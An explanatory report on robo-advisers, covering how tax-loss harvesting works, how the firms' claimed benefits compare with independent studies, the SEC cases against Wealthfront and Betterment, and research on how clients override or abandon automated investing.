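Clients of Schwab or Wealthfront could at least see the cash or the in-house fund listed in their accounts. Much of a robo-adviser's later work is harder to see because it consists of small trades that software decides on every day. The most heavily advertised are for tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment at a loss to cut tax and buying a similar one to stay invested. Wealthfront began offering it in October 2012 and Betterment in 2014. Both include it in their ordinary advisory fee and argue that it more than covers that fee for most clients.

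### How the software harvests a loss

US investors owe tax on a gain only when they sell, and they can subtract their losses from their gains. If their losses exceed their gains in a year, they can deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income and carry the rest forward. An investor whose fund has lost value can therefore save tax, but only by selling it.

The software follows roughly these steps:

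1. Record every purchase of a fund as a separate lot, with its own price and date.
2. Scan the account and compare each lot's purchase price with today's price.
3. If a lot shows a loss, decide whether the loss is large enough to take.
4. Sell the lot and buy a fund that tracks a similar but different index.
5. Avoid buying the original fund for the next 30 days.

The simplest rule for step 3 is a fixed threshold. *Tax-loss harvesting*, a study by Vanguard researchers (Paradise, Khang and Dickson, 2024), set it at a loss of 5 percent. Wealthfront (2025) describes a more elaborate rule in its white paper on the service. Its software multiplies the loss by the client's tax rate, then sells if the result exceeds the cost of trading plus the estimated value of waiting in case the price falls further.

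Steps 4 and 5 exist because of the wash-sale rule. An investor who buys the same or a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days before or after the sale cannot claim the loss that year. Usually the rule only postpones the tax benefit, because the loss reduces the taxable gain on the new purchase. If the investor makes that purchase in a retirement account, the tax benefit is permanently lost.

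The wash-sale rule covers all of an investor's accounts and a spouse's too, so a deposit, a reinvested dividend or a rebalancing trade can cancel a harvest. Betterment keeps up to three similar funds for most asset types, so it can put a retirement deposit into the third when buying either of the others would cancel a loss.

### What a harvested loss is worth

Suppose a client buys a fund for $10,000, it falls to $9,000, and the software swaps it for a similar one. The client can set the $1,000 loss against a gain elsewhere, which saves $150 at a 15 percent tax rate. But the client's cost for tax purposes is now $9,000 instead of $10,000, so when the client sells, the taxable gain will be $1,000 larger and the bill $150 higher.

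The financial planner Michael Kitces, quoted in Fox Business' *Assessing the true value of tax-loss harvesting*, compares this to "an interest-free loan from the federal government". The client's profit is whatever the $150 earns before it has to be repaid. At 5 percent a year, the $150 grows to about $244 in ten years, leaving $94 after repayment, or about $80 after 15 percent tax on the growth.

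Differences in tax rates can make the result much better or worse. A client who has no gains and deducts the $1,000 loss from income taxed at 24 percent saves $240 now and owes an extra $150 later. But someone who pays no tax on gains this year would save nothing by offsetting them, and would owe an extra $150 after moving into the 15 percent bracket. Betterment advises such people not to use the service. Clients may never owe the later tax if they give the investment to charity or leave it to heirs.

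The $94 also depends on the client putting the $150 back into the account to grow. The software cannot do this, because the $150 arrives as a smaller tax bill. Paradise and colleagues simulated thousands of investors and estimated that reinvesting the tax savings accounted for 25 percent of the variation in benefits, and the frequency of scanning for only 7 percent.

### Advertised and independent estimates

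Wealthfront reports that its median client's estimated tax benefit has been 5.5 times the client's fees. At a fee of 0.25 percent, that is about 1.4 percent of the account a year. To estimate the benefit, Wealthfront multiplies every harvested loss by the client's tax rate, assumes the client can use all the losses, and does not subtract the tax owed later. By this method, the $1,000 loss above is worth $150, but subtracting the later tax leaves about $58 in today's money.

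The same white paper contains a more careful example. A client with a $100,000 account, $4,500 of harvested losses and fairly modest tax rates gains 0.78 percent in a year, assuming the money grows at 8 percent and the client sells after 20 years. The gain is 0.51 percent with 5 percent growth and a sale after ten years. If the losses offset only long-term gains in the 15 percent bracket, the gain is 0.26 percent, almost exactly the fee.

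Betterment calculates that 69 percent of clients who used its service throughout 2022 and 2023 had potential tax savings greater than their fees. This figure also leaves out the later tax, and it includes a year when stocks and bonds fell together, which gave the software unusually many losses to harvest.

Independent estimates are mostly lower than the firms' own. In 2014, Wealthfront advertised a benefit of 1.13 percent a year and Betterment 0.77 percent. That year, Edesess, in *The Tax Harvesting Mirage*, simulated investors who saved from age 30 to 65 and then drew on their savings until death. They paid California's top tax rates, which favors harvesting, but had no gains outside the portfolio for the losses to offset. Daily harvesting added only 0.14 to 0.17 percent a year compared with a portfolio that rebalanced once a year.

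Two Betterment employees replied in Advisor Perspectives' *The Tax Harvesting Oasis* that changing a single assumption could greatly alter such an estimate, and cited a peer-reviewed simulation that had found 0.50 percent. Later studies confirm their point about assumptions.

Chaudhuri, Burnham and Lo (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss Harvesting Alpha*, applied monthly harvesting to the 500 largest US stocks from 1926 to 2018 and found a benefit of 1.10 percent a year. The benefit fell to 0.85 percent when they obeyed the wash-sale rule by holding the proceeds in cash for a month, and to 0.51 percent when they taxed short-term and long-term gains at the same rate. It was largest, at 2.29 percent, in the period that included the Great Depression, when few investors had gains to offset.

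These figures are probably too high for clients whose robo-adviser uses funds. A portfolio of 500 separate stocks nearly always contains some that have fallen, even when the index has risen, but a fund does not pass those losses on to its investors. Chaudhuri and colleagues also assumed steady monthly deposits, which keep adding new purchases that might fall below their purchase price. They assumed, too, that clients always had enough gains for the losses to offset.

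Paradise and colleagues show how much such conditions matter by simulating the same four types of household under good and poor practice.

| Estimate | Benefit a year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | About 1.4% | Client uses every loss, no later tax |
| Edesess | 0.14–0.17% | Top tax rates, no outside gains |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 0.51–1.10% | 500 stocks, monthly deposits, ample gains |
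| Paradise and colleagues, good practice | 0.47–1.27% | 400 stocks, daily scans, regular deposits, all tax savings reinvested |
| Paradise and colleagues, poor practice | 0.04–0.13% | One fund, quarterly scans, no deposits, half the tax savings reinvested |

These estimates apply only to taxable investments, and the last three only to stocks. An affluent household with a quarter of its portfolio in taxable stocks would gain 0.47 percent on those stocks under good practice, but only 0.12 percent on the whole portfolio. A robo-adviser that scans funds daily falls between good and poor practice. A yearly benefit of 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the taxable account seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary client, or $50 to $250 on $50,000. That is worth having at no extra charge, but it may not cover the fee.

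Several participants in this debate had commercial interests. Vanguard sells advice and funds. Kitces correctly criticized Wealthfront's white paper for ignoring later taxes, but he did not disclose his business relationship with Betterment, according to InvestmentNews' *Kitces, Wealthfront trade punches over online tax-loss-harvesting feature*.

### Wealthfront's promise about wash sales

In December 2018, the SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, and one concerned Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting. From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, the company's white paper told clients that it monitored all the accounts it managed for them "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale." According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the software had no such function. Rebalancing or a trade the client asked for could buy back a fund the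 software had just sold at a loss.

At least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in harvesting had some wash sales. The financial harm was small, because wash sales made up only about 2.3 percent of the losses harvested from 2014 through 2016. For a $50,000 account that harvests 4.5 percent of its value in a year, wash sales would affect about $52 of the $2,250 in losses and delay roughly $8 of tax savings at a 15 percent rate. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also faulted the company for having no written procedure to check the white paper against its actual practices.

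Wealthfront's July 2025 white paper repeats the sentence word for word. There is no evidence that it is false today, and the paper describes how trading a fund in one account blocks trades in the same fund in the client's other monitored accounts. But a client who read the sentence in both 2014 and 2025 would have had no way to tell that it was false in 2014. According to the fine print, harvesting may itself create wash sales, and clients must watch for conflicts with accounts they hold elsewhere.

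### What went wrong at Betterment

Betterment's software originally scanned each account every trading day. In January 2016, because of limited trading capacity, the company split its clients into two groups and scanned each group every other day. It did not analyze how the change might affect clients, and did not tell them about it. Scanning less often misses some losses, because a price can dip one day and recover by the next.

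Some of Betterment's marketing still described daily scans until April 2019. Whenever the software harvested a loss, the client got an email saying that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day."

The SEC's April 2023 order, *In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, also describes two coding errors that switched harvesting off in accounts whose owners had switched it on. One stopped two databases from exchanging information properly and affected at least 150 accounts. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts.

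Another problem affected clients who combined one of Betterment's portfolios with one designed by another firm. When the two portfolios used the same funds but ranked them differently, the software stopped harvesting those assets, because a sale in one portfolio could have led to a wash sale in the other. The precaution was reasonable, but Betterment did not explain it to clients, and one notice suggested that harvesting would continue as usual.

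| Problem | How long it lasted | Accounts that lost money | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every other day, advertised as daily | January 2016 – April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limit for combined portfolios | September 2017 – January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | November 2015 – January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

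The coding errors affected few people but cost each of them about 20 times as much as the change in scanning. An operator that looked only for problems affecting many clients could easily have missed the errors.

Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $9 million penalty, all of it set aside for affected clients. Those clients had lost an estimated $4 million.

### Three faults that need different checks

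Wealthfront's statement was false from the start, and anyone who compared the white paper with a description of the software could have seen this immediately, without looking at client accounts.

Betterment's statement about daily scans was true until its engineers changed the software. To catch this kind of fault, someone has to reread the firm's promises every time the code changes. Betterment adopted such a policy in July 2017, 18 months after the change, but a review of new changes would not necessarily reveal an old one. The SEC found that until April 2021 the company lacked adequate procedures to ensure that its engineers talked with the compliance staff who reviewed its disclosures.

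Neither of those checks would have caught the coding errors, because the software's design matched the promise and the software worked as designed for nearly all clients. Finding such errors requires looking at results, for example by listing accounts that have harvesting switched on but have harvested nothing while similar accounts have harvested plenty. Betterment would have had trouble doing this from March 2016 to October 2017, when it did not keep accurate records of which clients had switched harvesting on. Edesess had warned in 2014 that the complexity of daily harvesting made programming bugs more likely.

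### Why almost no clients noticed

Betterment found both coding errors because outsiders asked questions. A client's inquiry in June 2018 exposed the error in the trust accounts. In January 2019, an adviser whose clients used Betterment asked how much harvesting their accounts received, which led the company to the database error. Such questions were rare among the thousands of affected clients.

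Clients cannot check tax-loss harvesting mainly because a missed harvest leaves no record. An account statement lists the trades the software made, and a client would have to work out which others it should have made. Betterment emailed clients when it harvested a loss, so a client whose harvesting was switched off by mistake got no emails, just as a client whose investments had only risen would have got none.

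Clients also had no typical amount of harvesting to compare with their own. Wealthfront's records show that harvested losses vary substantially with the year a client joined, because a client who invests just before a fall has many more losses to take than one who invests just before a long rise. Deposits and the client's level of risk also affect the amount. A low figure could therefore be due to a fault, a calm market or an old account.

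The loss from less frequent scanning was also small for each client, averaging $76 over more than three years, or about $23 a year. It would have shown up only as a slightly higher tax bill. To detect it, a client would have had to rerun the scan on every lot for every trading day, using a selling rule the client didn't know in detail.

Wealthfront's clients had a little more information, because brokers report wash sales on annual tax forms. But a client would have had to notice the entry, remember the promise in the white paper, and check that the purchase did not result from their own deposit or trade in another account.

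The outside adviser who questioned Betterment probably had the advantage of seeing several clients' accounts at once. Betterment had many more accounts to compare but did not find either error itself.

### Disloyalty and failure to do what was promised

At Schwab, the cash that lowered clients' returns raised the company's income, but neither Wealthfront nor Betterment earned a higher fee when harvesting went wrong. Their percentage fees even gave them a slight reason to get it right, since clients who reinvest their tax savings have more assets on which to pay fees. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore not have prevented these faults. Examiners can look for disloyalty by asking who gains from a decision, but to find broken promises like these, they have to test whether the software does what the firm says it does.

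The SEC found that Wealthfront and Betterment had each violated a section of the US Investment Advisers Act that prohibits practices that deceive clients. Negligence is enough to violate that section, so the agency did not need to show that anyone meant to mislead clients.

The distinction is less clear for new clients' money, because a firm profits from a promise that attracts customers even though it does not profit from a bug. Betterment said on one web page that its harvesting ran throughout each day and could reduce taxes "better than other automated tax harvesting tools."

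A firm that discovers a fault also has a financial reason to play it down. Betterment worked out that the database error had lasted nearly three years, but told affected clients that they might have missed some opportunities in 2018. It fixed the error in the trust accounts without telling the other owners because it had wrongly concluded that nobody had lost money. In July 2018 it added a clause to its client contract saying it did not guarantee how often it would harvest, and did not notify existing clients.

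In its order, the SEC doesn't accuse Betterment of deliberately hiding the errors, and confusion inside the company could explain much of this. The order records about $37,600 in credits to clients from that time, less than 1 percent of the $4 million they had lost.

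## What clients understand, and when they override or leave

The adviser who questioned Betterment about its tax-loss harvesting uncovered a fault that the affected clients had missed. Those clients could have asked the same question or moved their money elsewhere. Disclosure rules rely on clients taking such steps, because a disclosure protects nobody unless someone reads it and acts on it. Clients do sometimes overrule or leave a robo-adviser, but the evidence links these decisions more to recent gains and losses, and to how clients feel about the service, than to the quality of its work.

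### What clients know

Price should be the easiest thing for clients to know. NAPA-Net, a news site for retirement-plan advisers, reported a US survey in which 49 percent of respondents did not know how financial advisers structure their fees and another 36 percent had only a vague idea. MagnifyMoney's *63% of Americans Open to Using a Robo-Advisor* puts the share who felt fully knowledgeable at 16 percent. These are self-ratings, so the true share may be lower. Only 1 percent of respondents with investments used a robo-adviser, so the survey describes the public rather than robo-adviser clients. Those clients may know more, because most robo-advisers advertise a single percentage fee.

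Clients can know the percentage fee they are charged without knowing their full cost. Schwab's advisory fee was zero, but that figure did not include what the cash in clients' portfolios cost them.

Clients also have trouble learning how much risk they are taking. Bianchi and Brière's *Robo-Advising: Less AI and More XAI?* (2021) cites a comparison by Boreiko and Massarotti of 53 American and German services in 2019. Portfolios for a "moderate" investor held 56 percent in stocks on average, with a range of 14 to 100 percent. If stocks fell by 30 percent and other assets held their value, a "moderate" client with $50,000 would lose between $2,100 and $15,000, depending on the service. Few services publish the assumptions that would explain the difference.

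Investors seem to see explanation as a weakness of robo-advisers. In a survey of investors by Gallup and the bank Wells Fargo, about one in five of those who knew about robo-advisers thought them more likely than human advisers to put investors' interests first. Far fewer thought them better at helping people understand their investments, feel confident about them or grasp the risks.

Some of this ignorance is deliberate. Vanguard's hybrid clients, for example, would lose the time they saved if they checked the work.

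### Opening the black box

*Financial education and digital asset management* (Litterscheidt and Streich, 2020) describes an experiment in which people who received detailed information about the investment principles behind a robo-adviser's algorithm were more willing to let it manage their money. Litterscheidt and Streich conclude that operators would benefit from teaching prospective clients.

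That is good news for adoption, but it is little evidence about how well clients supervise. An explanation that makes people comfortable with a sound algorithm might make them equally comfortable with a flawed one. An experiment testing whether informed clients are better supervisors would have to give some of them a faulty algorithm and count how many noticed.

The lesson also led people to spread their money more widely and choose more cautiously when they invested on their own, yet they described themselves as less averse to risk than before. This is a problem for operators that rely on a questionnaire, because a client who reads the explanation first might score as more willing to take risks even though their own choices have become more cautious. An operator could check for this by showing the explanation to a random half of new clients before the questionnaire and to the rest afterward.

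### Whether people avoid algorithms

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. The idea became popular after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid algorithms once they have seen them make mistakes. Later results are mixed. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reviews them and cites Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice. In experiments about money, Holzmeister and colleagues (2022) found investors more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, and Germann and Merkle (2022) found no strong preference for either.

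Most of these experiments compare an algorithm with a human adviser. But people with small savings can't afford a human adviser, so their realistic alternative to an algorithm is no advice. Lambrecht and colleagues therefore offered 1,000 British adults a place in a ten-week investment experiment and varied what they said about it. Some heard that an algorithm would advise them, some that it would invest for them unless they overruled it, and the rest heard nothing about algorithms. About 80 percent of each group signed up.

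What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In *In Design and Humans we Trust*, Breuer, Breuer and Renerken asked volunteers from a German university's database to divide a hypothetical €50,000 among stocks, funds and a safe account, then gave them software-generated advice. In one version, a professional human adviser passed on the advice over a video call. Participants reported more trust when a person was involved but followed the advice less. Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion, meaning that people would rather lose money through bad luck than because someone let them down. This fits their finding that the effect depended on how much a participant disliked uncertainty. However, results from a brief video call with a stranger may not apply to an adviser whom a client has known for years.

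### Judging an algorithm by its luck

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation depends on people being able to see an algorithm's mistakes, but in a market, a decision's outcome often doesn't match its quality. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, built an experiment to separate the two.

In one experiment, 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three imaginary stocks three times a day for three weeks. Each stock was in a good phase, when its price rose 70 percent of the time, or a bad one, when it rose 30 percent of the time. Each phase had an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next round. A stock that had just risen was more likely than not to rise again, so the best strategy was usually to keep winners and sell losers, the reverse of the disposition effect.

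Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose between the two for the third. Some had an algorithm that followed the best strategy, and others had one that made no trades. In both cases, the algorithm controlled every second round.

Even the best strategy was right only 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for doing nothing. In a week with 63 decisions (three stocks, 21 rounds), chance alone would typically move a trader's success rate by about 6 points. That is more than the best strategy's 4.8-point advantage, so nobody could have judged the algorithm reliably from one week's results.

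Overall, 37 percent of participants chose the algorithm for the final week. The share was 46 percent among the quarter who had been least successful on their own and 31 percent among the most successful quarter. People with a stronger disposition effect, who had more need of help with that bias, were somewhat less likely to adopt the algorithm, at about 32 percent against 40 percent for those with a weaker one.

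The same thing could easily happen with a real portfolio, only more slowly. A client who picked a few stocks just before a rise has a vivid reason to distrust a diversified portfolio, and a client who joined one just before a fall has a reason to leave it.

### Design that makes advice easier to accept

An operator can get clients to follow its recommendations more closely without improving them. Breuer and colleagues gave some participants a plain black-and-white screen with formal language and others a colorful one with smiley faces and a chatty tone. Participants with the colorful screen followed the advice more closely.

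Participants also followed the advice less when the questionnaire was longer. Some answered one question about risk tolerance, and others answered that question and 22 more about income, wealth, experience and similar matters. Breuer and colleagues had expected the longer form to make people trust and follow the advice more. An operator that cares mainly about acceptance therefore has a reason to ask few questions. At many existing services, a shorter form would not change the portfolio much, since few of the German services that Scherer and Lehner audited made real use of more than three answers.

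A more elaborate way to make software likable is to let clients talk to it. In *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2021) gave participants in a lab experiment a chat assistant called Charles, which had a human face, made small talk and gave investment advice on request. The market had six assets with different odds of rising, and nobody knew which was which. Charles always recommended the asset with the highest price, because it was the most likely to have the best odds.

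The 97 participants with access to Charles sold 23 percent of their losing holdings when they had the chance, compared with 14 percent for the 98 without him. Their disposition effect fell from 0.06 to −0.07, on a scale where zero means treating gains and losses alike. The strategy Charles recommended would have produced −0.45, so they followed only part of the advice. They earned €7.57 on average, compared with €7.40 for those without him.

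Back and colleagues think people found it easier to sell a losing asset when they could blame someone else for buying it. Participants who saw Charles as more human showed a weaker disposition effect. This link is less certain than the effect of having Charles at all, because participants rated how human he seemed after trading ended.

In another experiment, Back and colleagues compared Charles with a plain button that gave identical advice. People asked the button for advice more often, but they were more likely to follow the advice when it came from Charles. The two effects canceled out, so Charles's human features did not improve investing overall.

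In these experiments the software had no commercial interest in what it recommended, but a friendly tone or a human face could make bad advice more persuasive too. An operator that earned money from clients' cash, as Schwab did, could expect the same features to help it persuade them to hold more cash.

### Advice that clients must carry out, and trades that happen by default

Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment also compares two ways of using the same algorithm. Each participant started with £50 and chose each week how to invest it. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the value of their portfolios.

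A cash-like asset lost 10 percent of its value every week. Two risky assets could each nearly triple or lose 90 percent, but they never tripled in the same week, so holding equal amounts of both greatly reduced the risk. From week seven, participants could also buy a fourth asset that looked attractive but did worse than a mixture of the others in every outcome.

The algorithm used each participant's earlier choice among gambles to work out their best mix. One group received this mix as advice and had to make the trades themselves. For another group, the software traded automatically, and participants could overrule it. A control group had no algorithm.

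| | No algorithm | Advice only | Automatic, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Held the two risky assets in balance | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in the inferior asset, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Held only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss from imperfect choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row shows the difference in certainty equivalent between each person's choices and the best choices for their attitude to risk. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the person would value as much as the risky portfolio. Advice alone was worth £4.63 to the average participant, and automating the trades added £2.82, so nearly two fifths of the total benefit came from sparing people the effort of acting.

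Among real bank customers, too, offering good advice was not enough. Lambrecht and colleagues cite Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012), who studied customers after their bank gave them portfolio advice. The advice made no significant difference to the group as a whole, although the portfolios of those who followed it became more efficient. That comparison could overstate what the advice did for them, because people who follow advice may differ from people who ignore it.

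Participants often used the override badly. In about a tenth of weeks, someone in the automatic group moved to a portfolio worse than the one they already had. One participant wrote to the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices", though it was the inferior asset, and said they would overrule the bot from then on. The automatic group also moved further from the algorithm's mix after a week in which every risky asset had fallen, while the advice-only group showed no clear reaction.

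The size of the benefit is weak evidence about real services. The experimental market was far more volatile than a real one, and the algorithm used the exact odds, which no operator knows. Holding only cash was also a small mistake for cautious people, because the algorithm recommended that the most cautious keep 93 percent in cash from week four. Bianchi and Brière's French data suggest a much smaller gain from automatic rebalancing for actual savers.

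### What an override costs

Lambrecht and colleagues always let participants overrule the algorithm. Gaudeul and Giannetti made the algorithm's decisions binding for half of theirs, so their study directly measures what the override cost.

People who could overrule the best-strategy algorithm did so for 22 percent of its decisions. They overruled the algorithm that never traded only 12 percent of the time, although a skilled trader would have overruled that one more often. The instructions had explained each algorithm's rule in a sentence.

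The table shows how well participants traded in the first week, on a scale from −1 (always the wrong decision) to 1 (always the right one). People trading alone scored 0.02. The last column multiplies each algorithm's improvement over that score by the share of people who chose to keep it, as a rough measure of how much it would help if people were free to refuse it.

| Algorithm | Trading score | Chose it for the final week | Improvement × adoption |
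|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy, binding | 0.55 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Best strategy, can be overruled | 0.32 | 43% | 0.13 |
| Never trades, binding | 0.13 | 27% | 0.03 |
| Never trades, can be overruled | 0.17 | 37% | 0.05 |

With the best strategy, the option to override removed more than two fifths of the improvement and raised adoption by only 4 points, so the binding version did more good overall. With the poor algorithm, the option to override raised both the score and adoption. The calculation assumes that people who chose an algorithm would gain as much as the average participant. That may not be quite true, but the gaps for the best strategy are wide enough that a moderate error would not change the result.

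Whether clients should be able to overrule an algorithm depends on how good the algorithm is, and clients are badly placed to judge that. Gaudeul and Giannetti suggest that unskilled traders would do well to commit in advance to not overruling it, but that overconfident people are the least likely to agree to this.

### Who quits, and when

Clients can always override a robo-adviser by leaving. The best evidence on leaving comes from *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), a study of a large American hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. Software managed the portfolios, and human advisers handled everything else. The firm is unnamed, but the holdings in an earlier version of the study, which Rossi presented in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (2023), are mostly four Vanguard index funds.

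Clients with more than $500,000 had their own adviser. A scheduling system chose the adviser by matching the client's free times with those of advisers who had room for more clients. Because neither side picked the other, the assignment was close to random, so later differences between different advisers' clients probably reflect what the advisers did. At sign-up, the two sets of clients differed only slightly, in age, sex and time with the firm.

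Greig and colleagues rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed, leaving out the client being studied. Otherwise, a client who quit would have lowered the adviser's rating, making the result partly circular. They then compared advisers in the upper and lower halves of these ratings.

| Clients who quit in a month | Adviser in the upper half | Adviser in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35% | 0.47% |
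| Average return since joining was positive | 0.33% | 0.44% |
| Average return since joining was negative | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Last month's return was positive | just under 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Last month's return was negative | just under 0.35% | 0.58% |

After three years, 90.6 percent of clients with an upper-half adviser were still with the service, compared with 86.8 percent of clients with a lower-half adviser. A bad month did not change the quit rate among clients of upper-half advisers, but it raised the rate among clients of lower-half advisers by more than a quarter.

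The advisers had almost no influence on the portfolios, and their clients earned the same returns, but the advisers differed in how much contact they had with clients. Upper-half advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for lower-half advisers, and the extra time came from meetings the advisers had arranged themselves. When markets fell, lower-half advisers spent more time with their clients than upper-half advisers did, but it was too late to keep some of them. Clients of lower-half advisers also spent about a sixth more time on the service's website and logged in relatively more often when markets fell, apparently looking for reassurance or information they had not received.

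Almost everyone who left gave an exit interview, and the most common reason for leaving, at 29 percent, was wanting to manage their own money. Clients of lower-half advisers were more likely to give this reason or to disagree with the investment approach, while clients of upper-half advisers more often complained about cost or performance. Clients who leave over cost have at least understood what the service does and decided it isn't worth the price.

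Greig and colleagues write in their introduction that the choice of adviser matters most for clients who joined recently, but they report in their detailed results that an upper-half adviser gives longer-standing clients more protection against bad returns. This contradiction leaves it unclear whether advisers should concentrate on newcomers.

### How an adviser steadies a client

To explain these results, Greig and colleagues built a model of a client who does not know how good the service is. The client starts with an expectation and some degree of confidence in it, then revises the expectation as returns come in. Confidence works like past experience. A client whose confidence is equivalent to N years of data gives the next year's result a weight of

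1/(N + 1)

The estimated N is roughly 20 for clients of upper-half advisers and 12 for the others. Suppose that in a bad year the service returns 20 points less than the client expected. A client with N = 20 lowers their expectation for future years by 20/21, or about 1 point. A client with N = 12 lowers it by 20/13, or about 1.5 points, and is more likely to decide that the service isn't worth having.

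The model also includes a benefit that clients get from being in the service apart from returns, such as peace of mind or relief from distrust of automation. This benefit turns out to matter more than confidence. Having an upper-half adviser was worth as much as an extra 0.3 percent a year in returns, about the same as the fee. A client with a lower-half adviser would need a one-time payment of 9.6 percent of their starting wealth to be equally well off. That is a large sum for 18 extra minutes a year, roughly $73,000 for the average account of about $758,000.

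The figure depends on treating a client's decision to stay as evidence that staying is good for them. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish an adviser who gives clients better information from one who is merely persuasive. An adviser who talks a client out of a sensible decision to leave would look just as valuable. The firm also has a financial reason to keep clients, since lower quit rates were worth about 0.26 percent of client assets to it.

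Quitting the service is also different from selling in a panic. Many clients who left kept their accounts with the same firm and managed them on their own, and some may have kept the same funds.

### What laboratory and field studies can each show

A laboratory experimenter can decide at random who gets an algorithm and who may overrule it, and knows the best decision in every round, so can identify particular overrides as mistakes. But the stakes are small, the participants are often young, and a few weeks is too short for anyone to fear for their retirement. More fundamentally, in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment the algorithm's choice is correct by definition, so every departure from it counts as a mistake. If the earlier choice among gambles misjudged someone's attitude to risk, and that person corrected it with an override, the correction would appear in the results as a loss.

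Field studies use several years of data on real savings, and the software in them can be wrong. But researchers cannot see a client's true attitude to risk, so they cannot tell whether a client who left or sold was making a mistake. Most of these studies also compare people who chose a service with people who did not. Greig and colleagues avoid that problem, but they compare one human adviser with another. Every client in their study had some human contact, so the results do not show how many would quit without an adviser.

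The data also cover 2014 to 2018, when markets fell sharply at times but had no long crash, and the average client was 64 and wealthy. Younger clients of a fully automated service might behave quite differently in a crash like that of 2008.

### The same click for two reasons

An override lets clients protect themselves from errors the operator can't see, but it also lets them sell at a bad time, and the two uses can look the same.

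Take two clients with $50,000 each and 65 percent in stocks. One has a γ of 3, so 65 percent is about right under the assumptions used earlier. The other has a γ of 6 and should hold 33 percent, but the questionnaire got it wrong. Stocks then fall by 20 percent while bonds stay flat, and both accounts drop to $43,500. Both clients log in on the same day and cut their stocks to 33 percent.

Selling corrects a mistake for the cautious client, whose portfolio was too risky from the start and who may not have known it until the fall. The bolder client is probably panicking. If stocks recover their loss, the account ends at about $47,100, rather than the $50,000 it would have reached if left alone. If stocks instead fall by another 20 percent, the client who sold ends with about $40,600 rather than $38,300 and feels vindicated.

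The operator receives the same request from both clients, and neither a binding rule nor complete freedom serves them both. A binding rule would keep the bolder client invested, but it would also keep the cautious one in the wrong portfolio. It would also make it easier for an operator to exploit a conflict of interest, as with the cash that Schwab's clients could not remove from their portfolios.

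Compromises mostly work by slowing clients down or talking to them first. Wealthfront lets clients change their risk score only once a month, which delays a second change but not the first. A conversation can do more, because the adviser can ask why the client wants to sell. Greig and colleagues' results suggest that the conversation works best before the market falls, when clients can describe what they would find unbearable without having just lived through it. If the portfolio differs greatly from that description, the operator could treat the risk score as wrong and correct it while markets are calm.

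Trading by default and letting clients override, as in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, seems the best arrangement researchers have compared, because it helps clients who pay no attention and leaves the rest free to object. But the override does the least harm when clients seldom check their accounts, and those clients will not notice a wrong risk score, a missed tax-loss harvest or too much cash. Gaudeul and Giannetti's participants, who got a reminder every eight hours, interfered with more than a fifth of the best algorithm's decisions. Reminding them less often would have protected them from their own interference, but they would also have supervised the operator less.

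## What supervisors found and how long it took

Clients who seldom check their accounts depend on someone else to do it. In the US, this is mainly the job of the SEC, which supervises investment advisers, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that supervises brokers. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises both. These supervisors described several weaknesses of robo-advisers early on, but penalties for individual firms took much longer. In the three main American cases, they came six to seven years after the conduct began.

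### From registration to lawsuits

An American robo-adviser has to register, usually with the SEC if it is large and with individual states if it is small. Registration makes the firm known to its supervisor and requires it to file Form ADV, a public document that includes a client brochure on services, fees and conflicts of interest. Nobody checks the quality of the firm's portfolios at this stage.

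SEC staff then examine some of the registered firms. They request records and compare what a firm does with what it has told clients and what the law requires. If they find problems, they send the firm an unpublished deficiency letter listing what it should fix. Serious problems can lead to an enforcement investigation. The cases described below all ended in settlements. Clients can also sue, alone or as a group.

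All of this depends on the firm's own records, and Betterment could not answer some of SEC staff's questions because its records had gaps.

### Reviews from 2016 to 2018

FINRA reviewed a selection of digital advice tools in 2016. Its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* reminded brokers of their existing obligations and suggested good practices, but created no new legal requirements. The main warning in the part reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice* was that a badly designed or incorrectly coded algorithm may make errors in the same direction for many investors. FINRA also warned that when a married couple has several accounts, harvesting tax losses in one could produce losses they can't use.

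FINRA cited a test in which the research firm Cerulli Associates asked seven tools to invest for the same imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement. The recommended share of stocks ranged from 51 to 90 percent. Under the return and volatility assumed in earlier sections, if 51 percent was right for this person, the 90 percent portfolio would cost them about 0.75 percent a year, three times the typical advisory fee. FINRA said firms should understand the assumptions in their software and decide whether they agree with them, but it did not say which of the seven answers were acceptable.

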